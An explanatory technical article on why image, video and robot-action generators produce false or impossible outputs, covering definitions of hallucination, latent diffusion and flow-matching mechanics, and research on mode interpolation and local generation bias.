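# How image, video and action generators fail, and how their errors differ from language-model hallucinations

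## What do these models generate, and what counts as an error?

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of data, such as text, photographs, video clips or recorded robot-arm movements, to produce new examples of the same kind. Chatbots, image and video generators and many current robot controllers are generative models, and all of them sometimes produce output that looks well formed but is false, unsupported or impossible. In text, such an error is usually called a "hallucination". Researchers now use the same word for a generated picture of a hand with six fingers and for a robot gripper that closes on nothing, though these errors arise in different ways and require different tests to detect.

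### Sampling from a learned distribution

The standard account treats a dataset as a set of draws from a probability distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$. For photographs, this distribution gives some probability to every picture a camera could plausibly take, and none to nearly all other possible pixel grids, which look like static. The outputs that a distribution can produce make up its *support*. Nobody can write $p_{\text{data}}$ down, so engineers build a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and tune them until its distribution, $p_\theta$, fits the training examples well. To generate an output $x$, the model samples from $p_\theta$. Most uses add a condition $c$, such as a prompt, a document or a camera image, and the model samples from $p_\theta(x \mid c)$.

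The training examples cover only a small part of the support, so $p_\theta$ has to fill in the rest. A model that could not do this would only return copies of those examples. Filling in can also cause errors, because the fitted distribution may put probability where the true distribution has none. The sampling procedure itself does not check whether a sample is true, so a sentence can be highly probable given the words before it and still be wrong.

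*Language models* split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict them one at a time:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\, c)$$

The program draws a token, appends it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. A wrong token stays in place and becomes part of the input to every later prediction.

*Diffusion models* start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture or a clip remains. A neural network trained on images with added noise estimates what to remove. All parts of the picture form together, rather than one after another like the words from a language model.

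*Policies* output actions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, a test suite for robot policies, treat each step as two linked draws, one by the policy and one by the environment, so that their probabilities multiply:

$$p(a_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, o_t, l) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)\; P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

At time $t$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ receives an instruction $l$ and an observation $o_t$, usually camera images, and samples an action $a_t$. The environment, with dynamics $P$, then moves from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, which determines what the cameras record next. A pretrained vision-language model often processes the instruction and images, and the whole system is then called a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

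Policies differ from the other two families in their output but use the same methods. Some generate actions as tokens, one after another. Others, as Soh and Lim (2026) describe in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, turn random noise into a whole trajectory or a short run of actions, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. A policy can therefore show the typical errors of either family, and each error also changes the scene from which the next action starts.

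### How "hallucination" changed its meaning

The word "hallucination" entered computer vision as a term of approval. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, enlarged small faces from surveillance footage by a factor of four to eight in each direction, which requires 16 to 64 times as many pixels. Their algorithm supplied the pixels that the camera had not recorded, using statistics learned from frontal views of faces, and they described these extra pixels as "in effect, hallucinated". The method was meant to add plausible detail with no basis in the input, which is quite close to what image generators do today.

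In language research, "hallucination" came to mean an error. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", which could be found with a simple search. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) later distinguished two prominent types: detached outputs, which are fluent but unconnected to the source, and oscillatory outputs, which keep repeating a phrase. Both types are judged against the sentence to be translated, and both depart from it almost completely.

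Research on summarisation set a lower threshold for hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document. They took 500 BBC articles, collected five one-sentence summaries of each (four by machine, one by the journalist) and had three annotators mark every summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. The researchers called an error *intrinsic* if it misrepresented material from the article and *extrinsic* if it added material from elsewhere. One article was about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. A system they had tuned for the task wrote that the election was in 2016. The year was correct, but it was an extrinsic error under their definition because the article did not mention it. The journalist's own summary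 contained the same addition.

Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were true, but found that over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) later put true additions in a separate category. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), Ji, Lee and colleagues gave the most inclusive definition of hallucination as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They distinguished *faithfulness*, agreement with the source, from *factuality*, agreement with the world. They also noted that what serves as the source, and how much deviation from it people tolerate, depend on the task. People tolerate very little deviation in a summary but more in open conversation, where a chatbot should also be engaging.

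Then chatbots began to answer questions with no source document at all, and many writers began using hallucination to mean any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Most recently, researchers have applied the term to *agents*, language models that operate software or plan for robots. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucinated action as one unfaithful to the task instructions, the interaction history or the current observation. In one of its cases, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. Its click on the second colleague's name failed, and although the screen still showed the conversation with the first, the agent sent the second colleague's details in that conversation. The paper treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. Clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucination, but opening the wrong page because of poor knowledge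 of the site is only a wrong action.

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested language models for household robots by checking their output against the observed scene. They gave 12 models a task description and a list of the objects present, then counted every object in the resulting goals that was not on the list as a hallucination. In one of the two simulators, when the scene contained none of the objects the task required, the hallucinated share of the objects mentioned rose from 1.5% to 37.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from zero to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models are now old, so these rates don't show how current systems perform, but the scoring method can still be used. As an example of the danger, the paper describes a robot that is told to put knives in a dishwasher in a kitchen without one, and may put them in an empty cabinet.

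### A definition with a stated reference

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to bring these usages under one scheme in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first circulated in December 2025. They start with an example in which a language model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation would probably call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-ended question answering would not, because it is true.

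Their solution is to make the evaluator name the standard in advance. A *reference world model* $W$ specifies the possible states of the world, the possible histories of interaction and the rules that both must obey. It can be a document, a database, a simulator or the rules of chess. A *view function* selects what part of $W$ bears on the input, and a *conflict policy* $P$ settles which source wins when two disagree. Together these yield a truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which labels a claim $c$, made in response to input $x$, as true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims that a user can observe in an output $y$, then

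$$y \text{ hallucinates with respect to } (W,P) \iff \exists\, c \in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

One observable false claim is enough to count as a hallucination. Under this definition, a poor decision based on a correct picture of the situation is a planning error, not a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction for agents. The scheme is easiest to apply when a computer stores the complete state of the world. *HalluWorld* (2026), the companion benchmark, therefore uses synthetic environments and takes its labels from the simulator's state rather than from human annotators.

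The unification is incomplete. Under this definition, a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts is "unknown", so the year 2016 in the London summary would not be a hallucination, although Maynez and colleagues counted it as one. In their summarisation example, Liu and colleagues add a rule that the article is a complete description of the events. That rule seems to make anything absent from the article false, so the year would count as a hallucination again. Whether a true addition counts therefore depends on the evaluator's choice, which the definition usefully makes explicit.

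A larger difficulty for image, video and action generators is defining the set of claims $C(y)$. Sentences make claims, but a picture of a hand need not assert anything about any actual hand, and a motor command is a list of numbers such as joint velocities. An evaluator can read a claim into either one ("human hands look like this", "there is an object at this point"), but Liu and colleagues leave the extraction of claims to whoever designs the test. For pictures and movements, the result would depend mostly on how that person extracts them. Soh and Lim avoid this problem for robots by replacing truth with validity, asking what would happen if the robot carried out the action. It seems best to keep requiring a stated reference but to stop requiring an explicit claim. A hallucination is then an output that looks well formed but is false, unsupported or impossible, judged against a reference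 that the evaluator names.

### Four references and a mug

Four references cover the errors of text, image, video and action generators:

- **The support of the data.** Could the process that produced the real data have produced this output?
- **The prompt or source.** Does the output agree with the instruction, document or image that the model received?
- **The physical world.** Do the laws of physics and the actual arrangement of objects permit what the output describes, shows or commands?
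- **The task goal.** Does the output bring about the result that the user wanted?

An invented example shows how these errors differ. A blue mug full of coffee stands on a table. A language model receives a photograph that clearly shows the coffee and writes "The mug is empty." An image generator receives the prompt "a hand lifting a blue mug" and returns a sharp, well-lit picture in which the hand has six fingers. A video generator receives the same prompt and returns a clip in which the mug rises while its handle passes through the fingers. A robot receives the instruction to lift the mug. Its arm moves smoothly to 20 centimetres left of the mug, closes its gripper on air, and rises.

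| Output | Support of the data | Prompt or source | Physical world | Task goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The mug is empty" | Passes: people write such sentences | Fails: the photograph shows coffee | Fails: the mug is full | None set |
| Six-fingered hand | Fails, if the real data holds only five-fingered hands | Passes: a hand lifts a blue mug | Passes: no law forbids it | None set |
| Mug passing through fingers | Fails as a sequence, though single frames may pass | Passes: the mug goes up | Fails: solid objects do not interpenetrate | None set, unless a robot is to copy the clip |
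| Grasp on air | Passes: the same motion occurs in the training demonstrations | Fails: the camera image shows the mug elsewhere | Passes: no collision, no joint beyond its limit | Fails: the mug stays on the table |

Support here means the support of the data as a whole, regardless of the prompt. If we instead consider what the data could contain *given* this photograph or this camera image, the empty mug and the grasp on air also fail, and the first two columns become largely the same. The verdict on the six-fingered hand depends on the data set. Some people are born with six fingers, so a photograph of such a hand can lie within the support of all photographs but outside the support of a data set with no such photographs.

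For robots, following the prompt and achieving the goal also overlap, since the instruction usually states the goal, but they are separate tests. A robot told to lift a mug by its handle may lift it by the rim, which raises the mug but doesn't follow the instruction. A plan can also agree with the scene and miss the goal. When told to turn on a washing machine that was not there, some of the models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested turned on the shower. The plan was useless and possibly unsafe, but because the shower existed, it would not be counted as a hallucination if only invented objects were counted.

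In an experiment that closely matches the grasp on air, Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulated arm to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then removed the bottle from the scene. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and performed the grasp. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Newer policies still make this kind of error, though the grasp itself can be physically faultless. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that policies mostly continued to handle the original object after the researchers changed the instruction to name another one in the same scene.

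The name for the empty grasp depends on the definition used. Zhang and colleagues call an action a hallucination if it disregards the observed state of the environment. Soh and Lim reserve "action hallucination" for movements that break physical constraints, and place a harmless movement that misses its goal in the broader category of "plan hallucination". Under Liu and colleagues' definition, whether the empty grasp is a hallucination depends on whether closing a gripper counts as an observable claim that there is something to grip.

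## How does a latent diffusion model make an image or a video?

The six-fingered hand and the mug that slides through someone's fingers would most likely come from a *latent diffusion model*, which works on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large modern image and video generators do the same. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) divides the system into three parts: an autoencoder that translates between pixels and the compressed version, a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers, and a denoising network that does the generating. Each part can introduce different errors.

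### Compressing the picture

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and many of them record fine texture that people barely notice. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) therefore first train an autoencoder. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers, the *latent* $z=\mathcal{E}(x)$, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into an image $\tilde{x}=\mathcal{D}(z)$ that should look like the original. (Some writers also use "latent" for the random noise from which a generator starts, but here it means the compressed image.) In the first version of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, each point of the grid covers 8 by 8 pixels and holds four numbers, or *channels*, so a 512 by 512 image becomes 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer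 than the original.

Compression can lose detail. If the latent no longer records a thin line or a small letter, the decoder can only fill the gap with something plausible. Rombach and colleagues compared reductions in width and height by factors from 1 to 32. Factors of 4 to 16 worked well, but at 32 image quality soon stopped improving during training because the compression had discarded too much. They warned that even at a factor of 4, the autoencoder could limit performance on tasks that need pixel-level accuracy.

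In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) treat the autoencoder's accuracy as an upper limit on the quality of the final images. When they raised the number of channels from 4 to 16, the reconstructions improved from 25.12 to 28.62 decibels on a standard measure of how closely pixels match the original. Newer systems compress less. The generators described in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) and *Lens* (2026) both use the 32-channel autoencoder from FLUX.2, another image model. With it, the latent of a 1024-pixel image holds one-sixth as many numbers as the image itself. This autoencoder performed best among those compared in *DiffusionBench* (2026), although the researchers could not tell how its makers had trained it.

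### Adding noise and learning to predict it

The denoising network learns from images that a program has deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, define a *forward process* of 1,000 small steps. Step $t$ shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance $\beta_t$, which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. If $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$, a single formula gives the result of any number of steps:

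$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean example (in a latent diffusion model, the latent of an image) and $\varepsilon$ is random noise of the same size. By step 1,000 the factor in front of $x_0$ has fallen to about 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains. If a noise schedule leaves too much of the image at the last step, the network is never trained on pure noise. Generation starts from pure noise, so this mismatch can also cause errors. Esser and colleagues mention grey images as one result.

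In training, the program picks an image, a step $t$ and some noise at random, and computes $x_t$. It then adjusts the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ so that its output comes closer to the noise that went in:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

The network receives only $x_t$, $t$ and the prompt, if there is one. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each is. When the noise is heavy, the clean image implied by this average is blurry.

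The predicted noise is also an estimate of the *score*, the gradient $\nabla_{x_t} \log q_t(x_t)$ of the log probability density of the noisy data. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. As Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, set out, the score for a known clean image is the injected noise multiplied by a negative constant. Averaging over the possible clean images gives

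$$s_\theta(x_t,t) = -\frac{\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Removing the predicted noise moves a sample towards more probable data, but the prediction is imperfect. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found that the learned score is smoother than the true one, which can leave samples between modes. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) notes that an ordinary neural network's output need not be the gradient of any density.

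### One denoising step in numbers

Generation runs the process backwards. The program draws $x_T$ as pure noise and then, for each step from $T$ down to 1, computes

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t\, n,$$

where $n$ is fresh Gaussian noise, omitted at the last step, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength.

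Suppose each "image" in a data set is one number, half of them $+1$ and half $-1$. Let $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.8$, so that $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\beta_t = 0.2$, a much larger step than Ho and colleagues used. A clean value of $+1$ and noise of 0.5 give $x_t = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$.

The network receives only the 1.1. This value could also have come from $-1$ with noise of about 3.17, but Gaussian noise is rarely that large, and the odds favour $+1$ by about 133 to 1. The best prediction is the weighted average of 0.5 and 3.17, which is 0.52. The rest is arithmetic:

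1. The implied clean value is $(1.1 - 0.6 \times 0.52)/0.8 \approx 0.985$, close to the true $+1$.
2. The score is $-0.52/0.6 \approx -0.87$. It is negative, so the more probable values lie below 1.1.
3. Without fresh noise, the next value would be $\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.8}}\left(1.1 - \frac{0.2}{0.6} \times 0.52\right) \approx 1.036$.
4. One of the two noise strengths that Ho and colleagues tried gives $\sigma_t = 1/3$ here. If the draw is $n = -0.3$, then $x_{t-1} \approx 0.936$.

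At the new noise level, a clean $+1$ with no noise would be at $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.894$, so most of the noise has gone. If $x_t$ had been exactly 0, both clean values would have been equally likely. The predicted noise would then be 0, and so would the implied clean value, which never occurs in the data. Only the fresh noise would push the sample to one side. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a bad prediction at any step changes the input to all the later ones.

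After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. Rombach and colleagues train their autoencoder partly with an objective that rewards locally realistic texture. A decoder trained this way can turn a slightly wrong latent into detail that is sharp and convincing but wrong.

### How the prompt steers the picture

The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token. Early latent diffusion systems mostly used the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Newer ones often use a full language model. MOSS-Image, for example, uses Qwen3.5-9B as its text encoder, which has nine billion parameters, while its image generator has five billion.

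The denoising network then combines the text with the image through *attention*, an operation in which each position in the picture collects information from the positions most relevant to it. In the version that Rombach and colleagues used, *cross-attention*, the network computes a query $Q$ for each image position and a key $K$ and a value $V$ for each text token:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

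where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $QK^T$ measures how well each image position matches each token. The softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. For "a hand lifting a blue mug", positions where the mug is forming should give large weights to "blue" and "mug". The network learns these weights from examples, however, and no rule stops "blue" from colouring the sleeve as well.

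Most recent generators replace the older denoising network, a convolutional design called a U-Net, with a *diffusion transformer*, which cuts the latent into small patches and treats each patch as a token. MOSS-Image represents a 1024-pixel image with 4,096 such tokens. Stable Diffusion 3 (Esser et al.) puts the text and image tokens into one sequence, so the representation of the text can also change as the picture forms. The model also receives a single vector for the whole prompt, but this vector keeps only coarse information. The text encoder can lose the relation between objects. If its vectors hardly distinguish "a mug on a book" from "a book on a mug", the denoising network cannot recover the difference.

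Training captions can lose the same information, because people who caption photographs tend to name the main subject and leave out the background and layout. Esser and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one on the original captions and one on an even mix of original captions and captions written by a vision-language model. With the mix, the share of images with objects in the requested positions rose from 6.5% to 18%, and the share with colours on the right objects rose from 11.75% to 24.75%. Both models were small and are now old, so the gain matters more here than the low scores. Lens adds an earlier step, in which a "Reasoner" rewrites a vague request as a detailed prompt. Such a rewriter can add details that the user never wanted.

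### Guidance

Attention alone often leaves the picture only loosely tied to the prompt. *Classifier-free guidance* strengthens the tie. During training, the program deletes the prompt from some examples at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the prompt $c$ and without it. During generation it makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

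With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prediction, and a larger $w$ gives the prompt more influence. Many writers use $\gamma = 1 + w$ instead. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that the prompt has no effect at $\gamma = 0$ and its normal effect at $\gamma = 1$, while values above 1 also push the output away from what the model would have produced without a prompt.

In the one-number example, suppose the prompt specifies the positive value. The prediction with the prompt is then 0.5, and the prediction without it is still 0.52. With $w = 2$, the guided prediction is $3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.52 = 0.46$, and the implied clean value becomes 1.03. Guidance has pushed the estimate above every real example. Guidance can cause exaggeration and a loss of variety. When Rombach and colleagues applied it to a model of everyday objects and animals, precision (the share of generated images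 that resemble real ones) rose from 0.71 to 0.87, while recall (how much of the variety of real images the model covers) fell from 0.62 to 0.48.

### Flow matching

Many current generators learn a velocity instead of the noise. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, describe a method that connects noise and data by paths and trains a network to predict the direction and speed of travel. In the most common version the paths are straight. Let $s$ run from 0 (noise) to 1 (data), and leave out a very small constant that Lipman and colleagues include. Then

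$$x_s = (1-s)\,\varepsilon + s\,x_0, \qquad v = x_0 - \varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_s, s) - (x_0 - \varepsilon)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

To generate a sample, the program starts with noise and repeatedly moves it a short distance along the predicted velocity. Esser and colleagues define time in the opposite direction, from data to noise, which only reverses the velocity's sign. The older diffusion process is a special case of the same framework, with curved paths.

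Although each training path is straight, the path that a sample follows usually bends, because the network again learns an average. Suppose the clean value is $+1$ and the noise is 0.5. Halfway along, the sample is at 0.75 and the true velocity is 0.5. But 0.75 could also have come from $-1$ with noise of 2.5, which is about 20 times less likely, so the best prediction is only 0.31. A program that covered the remaining half in one step would end at $0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.31 \approx 0.905$, which is not in the data. With smaller steps, the sample drifts towards $+1$ and the odds in favour of $+1$ grow, which corrects the predicted velocity. Taking too few steps can therefore introduce an error. When Esser and colleagues cut the number of steps from 50 to 5 in three models, a standard score for how well the image matches the prompt fell by 4.3% in the smallest model and 2.7% in the largest.

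They also ranked 61 training recipes. Only flow-matching variants that trained more on intermediate noise levels beat the older noise-prediction recipe. Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models both use flow matching, but *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls them diffusion models "for convenience", as is common. The loose name matters little for a study of errors, because in both methods a network learns an average over possible clean images and a sampler turns it into one picture over many steps.

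### From pictures to video

A video generator compresses time as well as space. According to *FrameForge* (2026), the autoencoder of HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open video model, reduces height and width by a factor of 16 and turns $4f+1$ frames into $f+1$ latent frames. A clip of 121 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels would become 31 latent frames of 80 by 45 positions, or 111,600 positions in all. Each latent frame after the first represents four video frames, so the compression can lose details such as fast movement.

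The denoising network then processes the clip as one block. *Loopy* (2026) explains that recent video transformers use full attention over space and time: every patch can draw on every other patch in every frame, and a code attached to each patch marks its position in height, width and time. A mug in the last frame can therefore take its colour and shape from the mug in the first. But the network has to learn from data that the two are the same mug, so an object can lose its identity and change, split or disappear. Similarly, *PAIWorld* (2026), which describes a video model for robots with several cameras, says that simply giving the network the tokens of all the views together, and leaving it to work out which parts correspond, is not enough for a consistent three-dimensional scene.

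Full attention also takes a lot of computation. The amount grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a clip twice as long needs about four times as much computation in these layers. Generation often takes hundreds of passes through the network, and *RhymeFlow* (2026) describes the computation needed to make long, high-resolution clips this way as prohibitive.

A model can also extend a video piece by piece. *SCOPE* (2026), which generates footage of shooting games, continues from a given picture. The picture's latent replaces the noise at the first position in time, and the network generates only the frames that follow. A program can make a longer video by using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next.

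The two methods allow different errors. When a model makes the whole clip at once, a later frame can still influence an earlier one until the last denoising step. When it extends a clip piece by piece, the finished frames are fixed, so a mistake in them becomes part of the input to the next piece, as a wrong token does in a language model. Small mistakes can add up to a gradual drift. If the program passes on only one frame, the model makes the next piece with no visual record of an object hidden in that frame.

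### Which systems work this way?

Developers of open models publish enough detail to show how their models are built. *BooM-VVT* (2026), a system for trying on clothes in video, briefly surveys the models that others build on, and *VoRTeC* (2026), a method for video compression, describes the open video model Wan 2.1. According to its report *Wan* (2025), Alibaba published the code and two sizes of the model, with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters.

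| System | Output | Published design | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Images | Diffusion transformer with joint text and image attention; flow matching | Esser and colleagues |
| FLUX | Images | The same type | *ConceptAttention* |
| Qwen-Image | Images | Diffusion transformer with joint text and image attention | *BooM-VVT* |
| MOSS-Image | Images | Diffusion transformer; separate text encoder and autoencoder, both left unchanged in training | *MOSS-Image Technical Report* |
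| Lens | Images | Latent diffusion transformer with a separate prompt rewriter | *Lens* |
| Wan 2.1 | Video | Diffusion transformer over space-time latents; flow matching | *VoRTeC* |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Video | Diffusion transformer with joint text and video attention; flow matching | *FrameForge* |

The evidence on closed products is weaker. *Generative Models* says OpenAI's Sora is built on the diffusion transformer, and *RhymeFlow* lists Sora and Kling, another closed video generator, among the successes of that architecture. Neither work comes from the companies that make these generators. *AttentionBender* (2026) presents Sora, Google's Veo and Runway as three major commercial platforms and says that diffusion dominates both commercial and open systems, but it does not say which specific design any of the three uses.

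Some image generators don't use diffusion. Rombach and colleagues describe older ones that compress a picture into a sequence of discrete codes and use a transformer to predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words. Keeping the sequence short required strong compression, which limited the detail these generators could show. A closed product could use a modern version of this method, or combine it with diffusion, and a user could not tell from the picture alone. An extra finger in an image from such a product is therefore weak evidence about diffusion models, and claims about how diffusion causes an error need tests on models whose design is public.

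## Why do image generators draw extra fingers and meaningless text?

Researchers usually study these errors by training a small diffusion model on pictures that all obey a known rule, such as "every hand has five fingers". If the model then draws a hand with six, it cannot have copied the mistake from its training data. These experiments have produced two main explanations. In score smoothing, the network learns too smooth a version of the score, the function that guides denoising, so some samples end up between clusters of real data. In local generation bias, the network generates each part of a picture mostly from that part alone, so correct parts can combine into an impossible picture.

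### Defining an off-support sample

Aithal and colleagues turn "outside the support" into a test. If $q$ is the density of the real data, the hallucination set is

$$H_\epsilon(q)=\{x : q(x)\le\epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is zero or vanishingly small. Any generated sample in this set is a hallucination. The small threshold allows for distributions such as the bell curve, whose density never quite reaches zero.

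Bhosale and colleagues divide the remaining samples into *memorised* ones, which lie within a chosen distance of some training image, and *generalised* ones, which are valid but farther away. A model that only returned copies of its training images would never hallucinate, so a low hallucination rate is a good sign only if the share of generalised samples does not fall.

Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on which data it is compared with, as with the six-fingered hand earlier. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) applies the definition to video latents and uses separate symbols for the distributions of real videos and training videos. A model that learns its training data correctly can still produce something that never appears in real data.

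### Samples between modes

Aithal and colleagues first looked for errors in data so simple that they could calculate everything. Each "image" was a single number, drawn from one of three bell curves with means 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The three curves are the *modes* of the data, its separate clusters of likely values. The point 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest mean, and the probability density there is less than $10^{-21}$ times the density at a peak.

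For this mixture the true score has a simple form:

$$\nabla_x \log q(x) = \frac{\bar\mu(x)-x}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar\mu(x)$ is the average of the three means, weighted by how likely each is to have produced $x$. At 1.49 the weights strongly favour the mean at 1, and the score is about −189. At 1.51 they favour the mean at 2, and the score is about +189. So within a distance of 0.02 the score changes from a strong push to the left to a strong push to the right. A neural network tends to fit a gentler slope to a jump like this. Near 1.5 its push is too weak, and a sample there may not have reached either mode when denoising ends.

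The researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 such numbers and drew 100 million samples. Some fell between the modes, where the training data had none. The researchers call this *mode interpolation*. It became rarer with more training data and more denoising steps, and when they widened the gap by moving the third mean from 3 to 4. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 modes, samples appeared only between nearest neighbours. In the last 20 or so denoising steps, the learned score was visibly smoother than the true one. When they sampled using the true score instead of the network, they found no samples between modes.

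Bhosale and colleagues deliberately varied the smoothness of the score. They trained a network on a similar mixture with a penalty on large weights, which limits how sharply its output can change. A stronger penalty gave a smoother score and more samples between modes, and so did a smaller training set. This is good evidence that smoothing causes the error in such mixtures, but the error was rare. Without the penalty, about 0.005% of samples fell outside the support in one dimension and about 1.2% on a two-dimensional grid. Image models break the rules of their training data far more often, so either something makes the error more common in images or there is another cause.

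The choice of sampler also affects how often these errors occur. DDIM, a faster alternative to the standard sampler, DDPM, leaves out the fresh noise at each step, so the starting noise determines the result. In the earlier example with data at +1 and −1, only fresh noise could move a sample away from exactly 0. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for mixtures of many bell curves. Late in sampling, a DDIM path moves quickly towards the line between the two nearest modes and can get stuck near the midpoint. DDPM's noise helps a path escape. In 100,000 samples from the same trained model, DDPM left far fewer samples between modes than DDIM, and the gap remained when both samplers took the same steps. Adding a few noisy steps near the end reduced DDIM's errors.

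Because their proof assumes the exact score, they argue that smoothing cannot be the only cause. But as they also note, the two samplers produce the same distribution when run exactly, so with the exact score almost no DDIM path should finish at a midpoint. The proof shows where a path can get stuck, but not what would bring many paths there. Errors in the learned score are the obvious candidate.

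### From numbers to shapes and hands

Aithal and colleagues then tested image generation with Simple Shapes, a data set of black and white images, 64 pixels on each side, with three columns. The first column may contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half, so no image in the data set contains the same shape twice. About 5% of the generated images contained a repeated shape.

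This is harder to explain as interpolation. Averaging a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. The researchers suggest that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal representation. They projected the activity of its middle layer onto a plane and found the two-square images between the region with the square at the top and the region with the square at the bottom. Such projections can distort distances, so this is only weak evidence.

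A model trained on 5,000 photographs of open and closing hands against a white background generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. Every hand in the training photographs was large and in plain view, so the errors can't be fully explained by the popular idea that photographs usually show hands small or partly hidden. The paper's hypothesis is that the extra fingers come from interpolation, but the experiment does not directly show this.

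### Correct parts, wrong whole

*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the different observation that image generators often draw letters correctly but arrange them into words that don't exist.

Their first test used rows of brackets with even numbers of both left and right brackets. Under this rule, any one bracket can be worked out from all the others, but if two are unknown, the rest give no information about either one separately. The researchers trained a U-Net with attention on pictures of such rows and used a program to read the results. The model soon drew clear brackets, but about half of its rows broke the rule, as if it had chosen each bracket by tossing a coin. With 16 brackets per row, it still did no better than chance at the end of training. With eight, it eventually reproduced many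 training rows, but a quarter of its rows still broke the rule.

In the second test, each picture contained four handwritten digits, and the two in the top row had the same sum as the two in the bottom row, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. Only 670 combinations satisfy this rule. The researchers held back 200 and trained a diffusion transformer and a U-Net on the other 470. By the end of training, about 90% of the transformer's pictures followed the rule, compared with 20.6% of the U-Net's. But valid combinations missing from the training data made up less than 0.5% of either model's output, so the transformer had learned theombinations it was trained on but apparently not how to add.

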